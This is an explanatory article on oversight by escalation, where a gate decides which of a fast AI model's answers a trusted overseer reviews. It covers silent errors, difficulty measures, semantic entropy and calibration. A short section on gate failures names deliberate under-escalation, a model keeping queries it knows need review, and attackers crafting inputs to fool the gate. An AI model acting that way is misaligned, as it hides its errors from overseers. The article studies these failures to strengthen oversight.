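# Unreliable difficulty estimation in oversight by escalation

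## How oversight by escalation works

Oversight by escalation is a way of supervising an AI system when checking every answer would cost too much. A cheap, fast model answers most queries. Queries that look hard go to a slower, more trusted overseer, which may be a person, a larger model, or a person working with many models. The general idea is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of models that may decline to answer back to 1970.

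Escalation means passing a query to the overseer instead of using the fast model's answer. The gate decides whether to escalate each query, and is often the fast model itself. A query that the gate does not escalate is a kept query, and coverage is the share of all queries that are kept. At 95% coverage the overseer reads only one query in twenty, so the protection it offers depends on whether the gate escalates the right ones.

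### Amplification and distillation

In AI safety, one route to this arrangement is through iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They meant it for tasks too large for one person to perform or even judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. Nobody can supply worked examples or reliable scores to train on for these tasks.

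The method starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X. H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H uses those answers to put together a final one. The combined system of H and the copies is called Amplify^H(X). It is slow, since every question takes several calls to X plus H's own effort, but it should do somewhat better than X alone. In the next step, distillation, developers train X to predict the combined system's answer directly. The improved X then helps H, which makes the combined system better again, and the cycle repeats. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. Later, X can answer simple questions, so H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple pieces.

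Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, so the result is evidence that the training loop is stable but does not show whether people can break up messy real questions in the same way.

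Early descriptions of the method differ on what to run after training. OpenAI's plain-language account describes the end result as a fully automated system. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the fast model never acts alone. The system calls it many times before each decision, as the Go program searches before each move. Running only the fast model takes little compute, but keeps every flaw in its imitation of the slow system. Running the slow system on every query avoids those flaws but loses most of the compute savings.

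### Why keep the slow system for hard queries

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use multiplication to explain why a distilled model will probably not fully match the slow system it imitates. The slow system can multiply large numbers exactly by splitting the problem up (8 × 17 becomes 8 × 10 plus 8 × 7) until only trivial steps remain. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and in general no model can do the work of an exponential tree of calls in one call. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call even from correct answers, and a distilled model has the harder task of learning from the system's own answers. The gap is milder in AlphaZero, the game-playing program, whose network plays impressively but imperfectly without search and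 much better with it.

The shortfall also tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Evans and colleagues cite a network trained on high-school mathematics problems that correctly answered 76% of problems within the range of its training and 50% of problems beyond it. That network learned from correct answers, so the figures show how a single-call model can degrade even without the added difficulty of imitation.

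Their third project explicitly proposes the hybrid of fast model and overseer, which they call adaptive computation. In its simplest form, the system runs the fast process on each problem, using one call to a neural network, and then decides whether to run the slow process too, using at most *n* calls to the same network. They suggest two ways to make the decision. Developers could run both processes on every training problem and use the results to train the system to decide. Or they could build a fast model with calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often it is right, and run the slow process when confidence is low. The document is a list of project ideas and reports no experiments on this one. Its three authors were not working on the projects as of June 2019.

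The stated goal of the hybrid was to balance accuracy against computing time. The gate's decisions matter more when the slow system also provides the supervision. In iterated amplification, H's sense of what makes a good answer enters the process through the way H combines subanswers. A query that stays with the fast model therefore gets only that model's imitation of H's judgement, so a bad decision at the gate reduces supervision as well as accuracy.

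### One query through the pipeline

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a more recent system, a chain from a small language model to a larger one to a human expert. The main experiments used Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters.

Suppose the system receives a question from a US medical board exam. The small model reasons in writing and gives an answer. A second prompt then includes the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The gate divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A correction fitted on 100 questions turns the result into an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If the estimate is above one threshold and the uncertainty is below another, the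 system returns the small model's answer as final. If the estimate is too low, the larger model answers the question afresh. If the uncertainty is high at either stage, the question goes to the human.

Here the small model is the fast model, and the larger model and the human are the overseers, with the human costing more. After the small model answers, a yes-or-no check determines whether either overseer sees the question. In other designs, the decision to escalate comes at a different point.

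A gate can act before the fast model answers, by filtering on the query alone. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, such a filter works with any model, avoids computing an answer nobody will use, and makes it clear why a query was or was not escalated. But it has only the query to go on. Designers mostly use such filters to catch inputs unlike the training data, and a filter of that kind cannot detect the fast model's mistakes on familiar types of question.

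A gate that decides whether to escalate after the fast model has answered, based on that model's confidence, can catch its mistakes, but the gate is only as good as the confidence score. In another version, "escalate" is one of the fast model's possible outputs. Training can then improve answering and escalating together, but the two become impossible to tell apart inside the model, so an auditor has no separate gate to examine.

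The remaining option is to have a separate component read the query and the fast model's answer and decide whether to escalate. Fanconi and van der Schaar compared this with self-checking by letting either the small or the large model run the yes-or-no check. Checking is cheaper than answering, because reading text costs less than writing out a chain of reasoning. They measured the accuracy each design gained per unit of added cost and compared it with the rate for replacing the small model with the large one outright. On easy grade-school science questions, the small model's check of its own answers was 4.4% below that rate, with a standard error of 16.7, so it had no measurable benefit. The large model's check was 118.3% above the rate, with a standard error of 15.8, but on the harder medical board questions its advantage shrank to 5.6%, with a standard error of 9.7. These are small models,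 and the size of the effect may well not carry over to larger ones.

### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong answer to a kept query. The overseer never sees it. Since either the fast model or the overseer has the final word on each query, the errors of the whole system split in two:

total error = errors on kept queries + errors the overseer makes on escalated queries

As rates, with coverage *c*, this becomes

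$$E = c \cdot e_{\text{kept}} + (1 - c) \cdot e_{\text{overseer}}$$

where $e_{\text{kept}}$ is the fast model's error rate on kept queries and $e_{\text{overseer}}$ is the overseer's error rate on escalated ones. The same bookkeeping underlies the research field of learning to defer, which trains a classifier together with a rule for handing cases to an expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) defines the loss of the whole system so that whoever makes the final prediction incurs the cost. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed charge for consulting the expert at all.

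In a hypothetical example, the fast model alone would get 500 of 10,000 queries wrong. The gate escalates 1,000 queries, including 320 of those 500. That leaves 180 silent errors in the 9,000 kept queries, a rate of 2%. If the overseer gets 1% of its 1,000 queries wrong, it adds 10 errors, for a total of 190. A perfect overseer would remove only those 10. Escalating 1,000 queries at random would catch about 50 of the bad ones and leave about 450, so most of the reduction in errors comes from how the gate selects queries.

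Some formulas in the literature omit one of the two terms. Fanconi and van der Schaar minimise a risk that counts errors only when the system does not hand over to the human, and adds a fixed penalty for each handover. This is reasonable when the human is nearly always right, but it understates the total when the human also gets the hardest queries wrong.

### What the records leave out

An operator would not know the figure of 180 in that example. Operators learn whether the fast model was right only when something more reliable answers the same query, and in a pure escalation scheme that happens only after the gate has escalated. Even then, "right" means agreement with an overseer who is sometimes wrong. Some silent errors surface later, when a customer complains or a program crashes, but there is no reason to think these errors are typical.

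Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, a term coined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). The paper uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and an evaluation that uses only those cases can mislead. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes an older version from medicine called verification bias, in which estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can go wrong because only selected patients receive the definitive test. Escalation closely resembles the medical case, with the gate as the screening test and the overseer as the definitive one.

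The missing outcomes also make it hard to compare gates. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and had repayment records only for the applications it approved. It was easy to evaluate an algorithm where it was stricter than the loan officers, but impossible to see what would have happened where it was more lenient. Escalation logs have the same gap. If a new gate would keep some queries that the current gate escalates, the operator can use the overseer's recorded answers to count the mistakes the change would let through. If it would escalate queries that the current gate keeps, the operator has no record of how many errors it would catch. The operator can therefore document the savings from a looser gate but not the benefit of a stricter one. In the worked example, the log alone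 is compatible with anything from zero to 9,000 silent errors.

Tuning the gate on live feedback has the same gap. Fanconi and van der Schaar adjust their thresholds as the system runs, assuming that the system receives the true answer whenever it hands a question over to the human. The system doesn't hand over questions it answers confidently, so its confident wrong answers never enter the data used for tuning.

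Learning is still possible under these conditions, but making fewer mistakes requires many more escalations. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a learner that receives feedback only when it abstains. They compare it with the rule in a given class that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. Over *T* queries, their schemes make at most about $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and about $T^{1-\mu}$ more abstentions than that rule, for any chosen $\mu$ above 0 and up to 1. They prove that this dependence on *T* is the best possible. With a million queries and $\mu = 1/2$, both figures are on the order of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

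Standard statistical corrections do not by themselves supply the truth for cases whose outcome nobody ever observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about patients whose treatment decisions hide whether they would have recovered, and uses expert guesses for those cases. The problem is easier to address in an escalation scheme, because the overseer can review a random sample of kept queries.

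### How the gate fails

A gate can let a bad answer through without anyone intending it, because its estimate is wrong for that query. The query may be of a kind that nobody tested.

Someone outside the system may also choose an input to mislead the gate. Hendrickx and colleagues include deliberately constructed examples among the unfamiliar inputs that a model may need to reject. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is of little use for predicting errors in this case, because the attacker searches for inputs that the gate misjudges.

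In deliberate under-escalation, the fast model has the information to recognise that it should escalate a query but keeps it anyway. Better difficulty estimates are the natural remedy for honest misjudgement and may make an attacker's work harder, but they do not help when the model already has a good estimate and does not act on it. In each case, the log shows the same thing, a kept query and an answer that no overseer has read.

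## What counts as a difficult query

A gate is supposed to escalate hard queries, but "hard" can refer to several quantities, and a gate that estimates one of them well may estimate the others poorly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares this to a school class, where different students find different questions hard. An escalation scheme involves at least a fast model and an overseer, and the value of escalating a query depends on how they compare on that query.

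### Five quantities

- Population difficulty is the share of some group of solvers who get the query wrong.
- Fast-model error is the chance that the fast model gets it wrong.
- Disagreement is the chance that the fast model and the overseer would give different answers.
- Gain is the overseer's chance of being right minus the fast model's.
- Weighted gain is the gain multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer.

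The queries and figures in this table are hypothetical. Gains are in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages. A wrong answer carries a loss of one unit for every query except the drug dose, where the loss is 100 units.

| Query | Solvers who fail | Fast model wrong | Overseer wrong | The two disagree | Gain | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous olympiad problem with its solution all over the web | 97 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
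| A question with a popular but false answer | 70 | 96 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The birthplace of an obscure poet | 92 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 5 | 5 |
| A tax calculation in four steps | 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A phrase in a dialect the overseer reads badly | 50 | 10 | 40 | 44 | −30 | −30 |
| A drug dose for a small child | 20 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 500 |

Each of the five measures ranks a different query as the most difficult. Almost no one can solve the olympiad problem, but the fast model has seen the solution, so escalating it achieves nothing. On the question with a popular false answer, the fast model and the overseer nearly always give the same wrong answer. The dose question looks easy unless the measure accounts for the consequences of a mistake.

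The measures also need different data. Population difficulty requires answers from many solvers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam mathematics, uses the percentage of examinees in a nationwide cohort who got each question wrong. Measures derived from models predicted the tested models' accuracy better than this error rate did, but the paper rejects them as a scale because defining difficulty as what models get wrong would make it impossible to test whether models and people fail on the same questions.

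Measuring a query's difficulty by whether the fast model gets it wrong requires an answer key. Asking the model to rate the difficulty itself is a weak substitute. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models' difficulty ratings identified the very hardest exam tasks but were otherwise barely related to whether the models succeeded.

Disagreement between the fast model and the overseer is the easiest quantity to learn from escalation logs, because measuring it requires only their two answers and no answer key. It is also the obvious thing to measure when developers have trained the fast model to imitate the overseer. However, when both make the same mistake, their agreement counts as a success.

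Measuring the gain from escalating a query requires an answer key and answers from both the small and the large model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) simulates escalation by running both models on every test question and then calculating what any given gate would have scored. An operator of a live system has both answers only for the queries that the gate escalated.

### The optimal rule

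For a query $x$, let $f(x)$ be the fast model's chance of being right and $o(x)$ the overseer's. To make as few errors as possible with a given amount of overseer time, a system needs to estimate the gain from escalation, $o(x) - f(x)$. Let $c$ be the smallest gain that the operator considers worth an escalation. If $c = 0.04$, the operator would accept 25 escalations to prevent one error.

Keeping the query has an expected cost of $1 - f(x)$, the chance that the fast model is wrong. Escalating it costs $1 - o(x)$, the chance that the overseer is wrong, plus the price $c$. Escalating is cheaper when

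$$1 - o(x) + c < 1 - f(x), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad o(x) - f(x) > c.$$

The decision on one query does not affect the cost of any other, so choosing the lower-cost option for each query minimises the total. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* Their result generalises one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, which did not include a cost for escalating.

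With a threshold of 0.04 as the minimum gain for escalation, the rule escalates the tax calculation, the poet question and the dose question. With a threshold of 0.1, it escalates only the tax calculation. If some errors do more harm than others, the rule uses the weighted gain instead, which for the dose question is well above either threshold. Most operators don't have a threshold in mind, but they know how many queries the overseer can handle. They can get the same result by escalating queries from the highest gain down until the overseer's time runs out. The gain on the last query escalated is then their implicit threshold.

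Jitkrittum's group also show that the loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain and the price, so misjudging a query near the threshold hardly matters. At a price of 0.04, the loss is 0.46 of an error for keeping the tax calculation but only 0.01 for keeping the poet question.

### When the fast model's confidence is enough

The optimal rule depends on the overseer's chance of being right, which most gates don't estimate. Instead, they escalate when the fast model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this does as well as the optimal rule if ranking queries by the fast model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between that chance and the overseer's. Both rules then escalate the same queries at any given budget.

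In the simplest case, the overseer is equally reliable on every query, so the gain from escalation differs from the fast model's error rate only by a constant, and both rank queries in the same order. If the overseer is always right, the rule becomes the one C. K. Chow published in 1970 for models that may decline to answer. The order also stays the same if the overseer makes exactly half as many errors as the fast model on every kind of query, since the gain is then half the fast model's error rate.

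The small model's confidence alone is a poor basis for escalation when the overseer is a specialist. To show this, the researchers used a small image classifier trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a larger one trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When the larger model had seen all the other pictures too, taking its confidence into account added little. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, a gate based on the small model's confidence alone sent it non-dog pictures that it was bad at recognising. Comparing the two models' confidence gave clearly better accuracy, because the gate then escalated only the dogs. This comparison is impractical as a gate because it requires running the larger model on every picture.

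A fix that takes less computation is to train a small network on held-out examples to predict, from the fast model's output alone, where the larger model will do better. This network beat plain confidence in the dog experiment, especially when few queries could be escalated. But it can learn quirks of its training examples. In one version of the experiment, it did well on those examples but failed to generalise, even though it had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. And if the overseer's errors follow no pattern visible in the fast model's output, the network has nothing to learn and the gate falls back to plain confidence.

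The researchers found a similar problem with unreliable labels. They assigned random labels to the training examples in some categories of another image collection. The fast model had low confidence on images from those categories, so the gate escalated them to the larger model, which did no better. Confidence can mislead in the same way when a question is too vague to have a right answer, and it can also mislead when the mix of queries changes after training.

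All of these experiments used image classifiers, but the rule applies to any fast model and any overseer, including a human. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's answers is a specialist, so a gate that sends the doctor every low-confidence answer about tax law has the same flaw as the one that sent a dog expert pictures of furniture.

### Why the gain peaks at medium difficulty

Escalation helps on queries of intermediate difficulty, which the overseer can answer correctly and the fast model can't. Both answer very easy queries correctly and very hard ones incorrectly.

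Item response theory, a statistical model for analysing tests, gives each solver an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*. In its simplest form, it sets the chance of a right answer at $1/(1 + e^{-(a-d)})$. Suppose the fast model has ability 0 and the overseer has ability 2. On a question of difficulty −3, their chances are 95% and 99%, a gain of 4 percentage points. At difficulty 1, they are 27% and 73%, a gain of 46 points. At difficulty 5, they are 0.7% and 4.7%, and the gain is again 4 points. A gate that escalates the hardest queries first would start with those of difficulty 5, where the overseer helps much less than at difficulty 1.

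The downturn comes from the overseer's limits. If the overseer were always right, the gain would keep rising with difficulty, and escalating the hardest queries first would be correct. That assumption may well hold for a human expert checking routine customer questions, but it does not hold for iterated amplification, which is meant for tasks at the edge of what the slow system can do.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports data that fit the pattern. Bao, Cui and colleagues sorted 200 problems from American mathematics competitions into four difficulty bands and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two much smaller models. GPT-5.4 scored 33 points higher on the hardest band, 46 higher on the next and 31 higher on the one after that, but 6 points lower on the easiest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its advantage peaked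 at 77 points in the second-hardest band, though that band had only 15 questions.

The two ends of this pattern need some caution. On both tests, both small models scored exactly 0% in the hardest band and 100% in the easiest, which suggests that their results helped to define the bands. If so, the larger model could not have outscored them on the easiest problems. The fall from the second-hardest band to the hardest is better evidence, because the larger model had room to gain more in the hardest band and did not.

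Giving up on the hardest queries is a problem for oversight, because when the gate keeps a query that neither the fast model nor the overseer can answer, the fast model's wrong answer goes out unflagged. A good overseer might not know the poet's birthplace either, but could prevent the error by saying so. The rule above leaves out this benefit because it counts only right answers. Where "nobody knows" is an acceptable reply, $o(x)$ should be the chance that the overseer does not let a wrong answer through. The hardest queries can then again be the most valuable ones to escalate, provided the overseer is better than the fast model at recognising the limits of its knowledge.

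### Semantic entropy and AUROC

Confidence is one possible signal for a gate, and semantic entropy is another. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It relies on the idea that a model making up an answer tends to make up a different one each time.

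The calculation has three steps, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out. The system samples several answers to the same query, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share $p_j$ of the answers falls in group *j*, the semantic entropy is

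$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to log 10, when they all differ in meaning. Dividing by log 10 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the score is 0.35.

Farquhar's group claim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. In the table of hypothetical queries, the popular false answer would pass a gate based on semantic entropy.

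Researchers usually judge such signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen query that the signal should flag scores higher than a randomly chosen query that it should not, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if the fast model gets two queries wrong, with entropies of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with entropies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

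The AUROC measures only how well the signal ranks queries, so it does not depend on the operator's threshold or on how common errors are. Two systems with the same AUROC can therefore have very different numbers of silent errors. The AUROC does depend on what the signal is supposed to flag.

### One signal, three targets

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examines that last point. It uses a Gemma-3 model with one billion parameters as the fast model and a 12-billion-parameter version as the overseer. The models were tested on 250 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, with ten sampled answers per problem. The paper scores each signal on how well it predicts whether the fast model is wrong, whether escalating would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and whether the overseer would succeed. It measures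 raw difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution.

| AUROC on GSM8K | Small model wrong | Escalation fixes the answer | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Steps in the reference solution | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy was good at finding the small model's errors (95% interval 0.820 to 0.915) but noticeably worse at finding the queries worth escalating. Raw difficulty was no better than chance at finding those queries. This is expected, because escalation helps most at medium difficulty, while a ranking by difficulty puts the problems that neither model can solve at the top.

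Predicting whether the small model is wrong is different from predicting whether escalation would help. The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, but escalation would have fixed fewer than a third of those errors. The large model would have corrected 20.0% of the full set, and both models failed on 42.8%. The small model's answers vary whether or not another model could do better, so high entropy occurs with both fixable and unfixable errors.

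The large model's accuracy, 48.4%, is low for school word problems. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and if the cap cut off some good solutions, a better overseer setup would have fixed more errors. Entropy was still useful for choosing which problems to escalate. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. It also beat sending every problem to the large model, because the small model kept some problems that it got right and the large model got wrong.

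On a second sample of 150 GSM8K problems, the AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was 0.863, almost the same as before. The AUROC for predicting whether escalation helps was 0.648, with an interval that overlapped the one for raw difficulty. The first finding is therefore fairly solid for this pair of models on this benchmark, and the second is much less certain.

### Checking against the question alone

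The same team had an earlier result that looked just as good. On 96 made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. The team then tried a score that used no model, the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple text search can extract from the question. It scored 0.839 and 0.830. Rerunning the entropy calculation on the same problems moved its AUROC by about 0.04, so the two methods were tied. Sampling ten answers per question had predicted errors no better than this simple count, and the researchers withdrew the result.

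In the equivalent check on GSM8K, semantic entropy beat step count by a wide margin, 0.871 to 0.649. Pishehvar and colleagues regard this as a demanding test because the step count comes from the reference solution, which no gate could have in advance. But step count was a weak predictor even with that advantage. They did not test whether easily computed features of the question text, such as how many quantities it mentions, would do better, so the result leaves open how much of the information in semantic entropy a gate could get from the question alone.

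### What repeated sampling costs

Semantic entropy requires several answers from the fast model to every query, including the ones the gate keeps. If the system draws *k* samples, escalates a share *r* of queries, and pays γ times as much for an overseer answer as for a fast-model answer, the average cost per query is $k + r\gamma$. Sending everything to the overseer costs γ. The gate therefore saves money only if

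$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1 - r}.$$

With ten samples per query and 56% of queries escalated, the scheme saves money only if the overseer costs more than about 23 times as much to run as the fast model. Judging by parameter counts, the large Gemma model costs about 12 times as much as the small one, so the scheme cost 39% more than using the large model for every query. Five samples predicted the small model's errors as well as ten did, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.862 in the same set of runs. Using five samples brought the scheme's cost down to 11.6 units, just below the 12 units for the large model alone, and its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 48.4% for the large model.

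*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off with a 0.6-billion-parameter model backed by a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The system escalated the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty scores. A score available from the small model's answer without extra computation gave 53.9% accuracy, only slightly better than the 53.0% from random selection. A score based on the order of the answer options gave 56.7% but required an extra pass through the model. At equal total compute, skipping the extra pass and escalating more questions worked better.

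This condition matters less when the overseer is a person. A human answer may cost thousands of times as much as a small model's, in which case a hundred samples per query would be worth paying for if they even slightly improved the choice of which queries to escalate.

The benefit of escalating also varies with the task. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tested escalation for scoring educational assessments, sets two conditions. The small model must agree less with human labels on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model must outperform the small one on the escalated cases. The large model did so in all three model families tested, by 0.17 to 0.26 on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The advantage was smallest in the GPT family, where the small model escalated 47% of cases and so included many that were only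 moderately hard. In the Claude family, it escalated 7%.

### Can one model's behaviour reveal difficulty for others?

A single model's signals might also indicate how hard a query is in general. Bao and colleagues tested this on HARP and E2H-AMC, two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems. They defined population difficulty as the share of a group of eight language models that got a problem wrong. When they examined one model's signals, they left that model out of the group so that its own mistakes could not create a correlation.

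They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. One of the strongest signals was how often a model's answers differed across seven rephrased versions of each problem.

| Correlation with population difficulty | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Instability under rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 |
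| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average uncertainty over the next token | 0.262 | 0.236 |

These correlations are moderate, and the quantity they are measured against is somewhat unstable. When the researchers split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had a typical correlation of 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. Agreement with the difficulty labels based on human data was 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP. The queries that are hard for eight language models therefore only partly match those that are hard for people, or even for another set of models.

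When the researchers looked only at problems the model had answered correctly, the signals still correlated with population difficulty. For instability under rewording, the correlation was 0.550 on E2H-AMC and 0.423 on HARP. They take this as evidence that the signals contain information about difficulty beyond the model's own chance of error. That information is only partly useful to a gate, because if the fast model has already given the right answer, escalating cannot improve it, however many other models fail. If a signal rises on such problems, the gate will spend some of the overseer's time on answers that need no correction.

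The same researchers then tried to use the signal to better choose which problems to escalate. Because escalation helps most at moderate instability, they escalated problems in that range and left those at both extremes to the fast model. The fast models were Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B, and GPT-5.5 was the overseer. They set the thresholds on 30 questions from each of four benchmarks and tested each fast model on 280 others, with escalation budgets of 10% and 20%.

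The largest improvement was for Phi-4 at the 20% budget, where accuracy reached 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for random escalation. The other three improvements over the best alternative were between 0.3 and 0.7 points, at most two questions out of 280. In three of the four comparisons, the best alternative was random escalation.

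## What a calibrated confidence score guarantees

A gate usually converts its signal, whatever it is, into a confidence score and compares that score with a threshold. The theory of such gates comes from selective prediction, the study of models that answer some inputs and abstain on the rest. In an escalation scheme, abstaining means sending the query to the overseer.

A calibrated confidence score matches how often answers given that score are right. An escalation gate depends on the answers most likely to be wrong getting the lowest scores, which calibration does not ensure.

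### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair of functions. One is the fast model, which gives an answer $h(x)$ to a query $x$. The other gives a confidence score $s(x)$. The gate keeps the query if $s(x)$ is at least some threshold $t$ and escalates it otherwise. If $y$ is the right answer, two numbers describe the gate's performance:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[s(x) \ge t], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr[h(x) \ne y \mid s(x) \ge t].$$

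Selective risk is the error rate on kept queries. If the threshold is low enough to keep every query, selective risk equals the fast model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk, though *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that selective risk does not always fall. If the fast model was right on the queries just above the old threshold, escalating them leaves a higher error rate among the queries still kept.

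An operator who can assign a loss to each escalation can calculate the threshold from that loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that this loss is hard to specify in some applications. The operator can instead set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) does this for a trained network, using a labelled sample to find a gate that meets the limit with high probability. The guarantee applies to queries from the same distribution as the sample.

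If the overseer's time is the constraint, the operator can fix coverage and minimise selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses the term "coverage-calibration" for finding the threshold that gives the desired coverage. Despite the name, this step does not make the confidence scores accurate, because it needs no information about which answers are right.

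### Chow's rule

In a 1957 paper on character-recognition systems, C. K. Chow derived the original rule for abstaining. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved the problem both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on the abstention rate.

The version with a price is the optimal deferral rule for an overseer that never makes mistakes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $\lambda$, the gate should keep a query when the fast model's chance of being right, $f(x)$, satisfies

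$$f(x) \ge 1 - \lambda.$$

At a price of 0.04, the gate keeps only answers with at least a 96% chance of being right.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated directly from how the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, queries at the margin have a 10% chance of a wrong answer, so escalating another 1,000 of them removes about 100 errors. Adding up these reductions over all thresholds gives the error rate without anyone checking an answer. But the calculation requires the true probabilities, and a real gate has only estimates.

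### What calibration promises

A score is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr[h(x) = y \mid s(x) = v] = v \quad \text{for every value } v.$$

If a confidence score is calibrated, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, so the average score of the kept queries equals the fast model's accuracy on them. Since every kept query has a score of at least $t$, selective risk is at most $1 - t$. A threshold of 0.98 limits errors on kept queries to 2%.

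An operator with a calibrated score could estimate the number of silent errors by adding up $1 - s(x)$ over the kept queries, even though the overseer never sees those queries. But to check whether the score is calibrated on them, the operator needs the right answers to some of them, which an escalation log does not contain.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a score is from perfect calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose half the answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 90%, and the other half fall in a bin with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 72%. The calibration error is then half of 0.05 plus half of 0.02, or 0.035.

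A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which queries to escalate. Suppose a fast model is right on 96% of queries and gives every answer a confidence of 0.96. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.97 escalates every query, while a threshold of 0.95 escalates none and keeps all the wrong answers. The risk limit holds in both cases, but no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones because they all have the same score.

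### A day of 100,000 queries

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 queries a day. The fast model alone would get 4,000 of them wrong. The gate escalates 10,000 queries, including 3,200 of those 4,000, and the overseer corrects 95% of the errors it receives.

- The gate keeps 90,000 queries, 800 of them with wrong answers. These are the silent errors, and the selective risk is 0.89%.
- The overseer corrects 3,040 of the 3,200 errors it receives and leaves 160.
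- The service gives 960 wrong answers in total, an overall error rate of 0.96%.

This assumes that the overseer never replaces a correct answer from the fast model with a wrong one. If it did so on 1% of the other 6,800 escalated queries, it would add 68 errors.

The same service could use different confidence scores. In the table, each gate escalates 10,000 queries and uses the same overseer.

| Confidence score | Calibrated? | Errors escalated | Silent errors | Total errors |
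|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 for every answer | Yes | 400 | 3,600 | 3,620 |
| 0.991 for 90,000 answers, 0.68 for the other 10,000 | Yes | 3,200 | 800 | 960 |
| 0.60 for every right answer, 0.55 for every wrong one | No | 4,000 | 0 | 200 |

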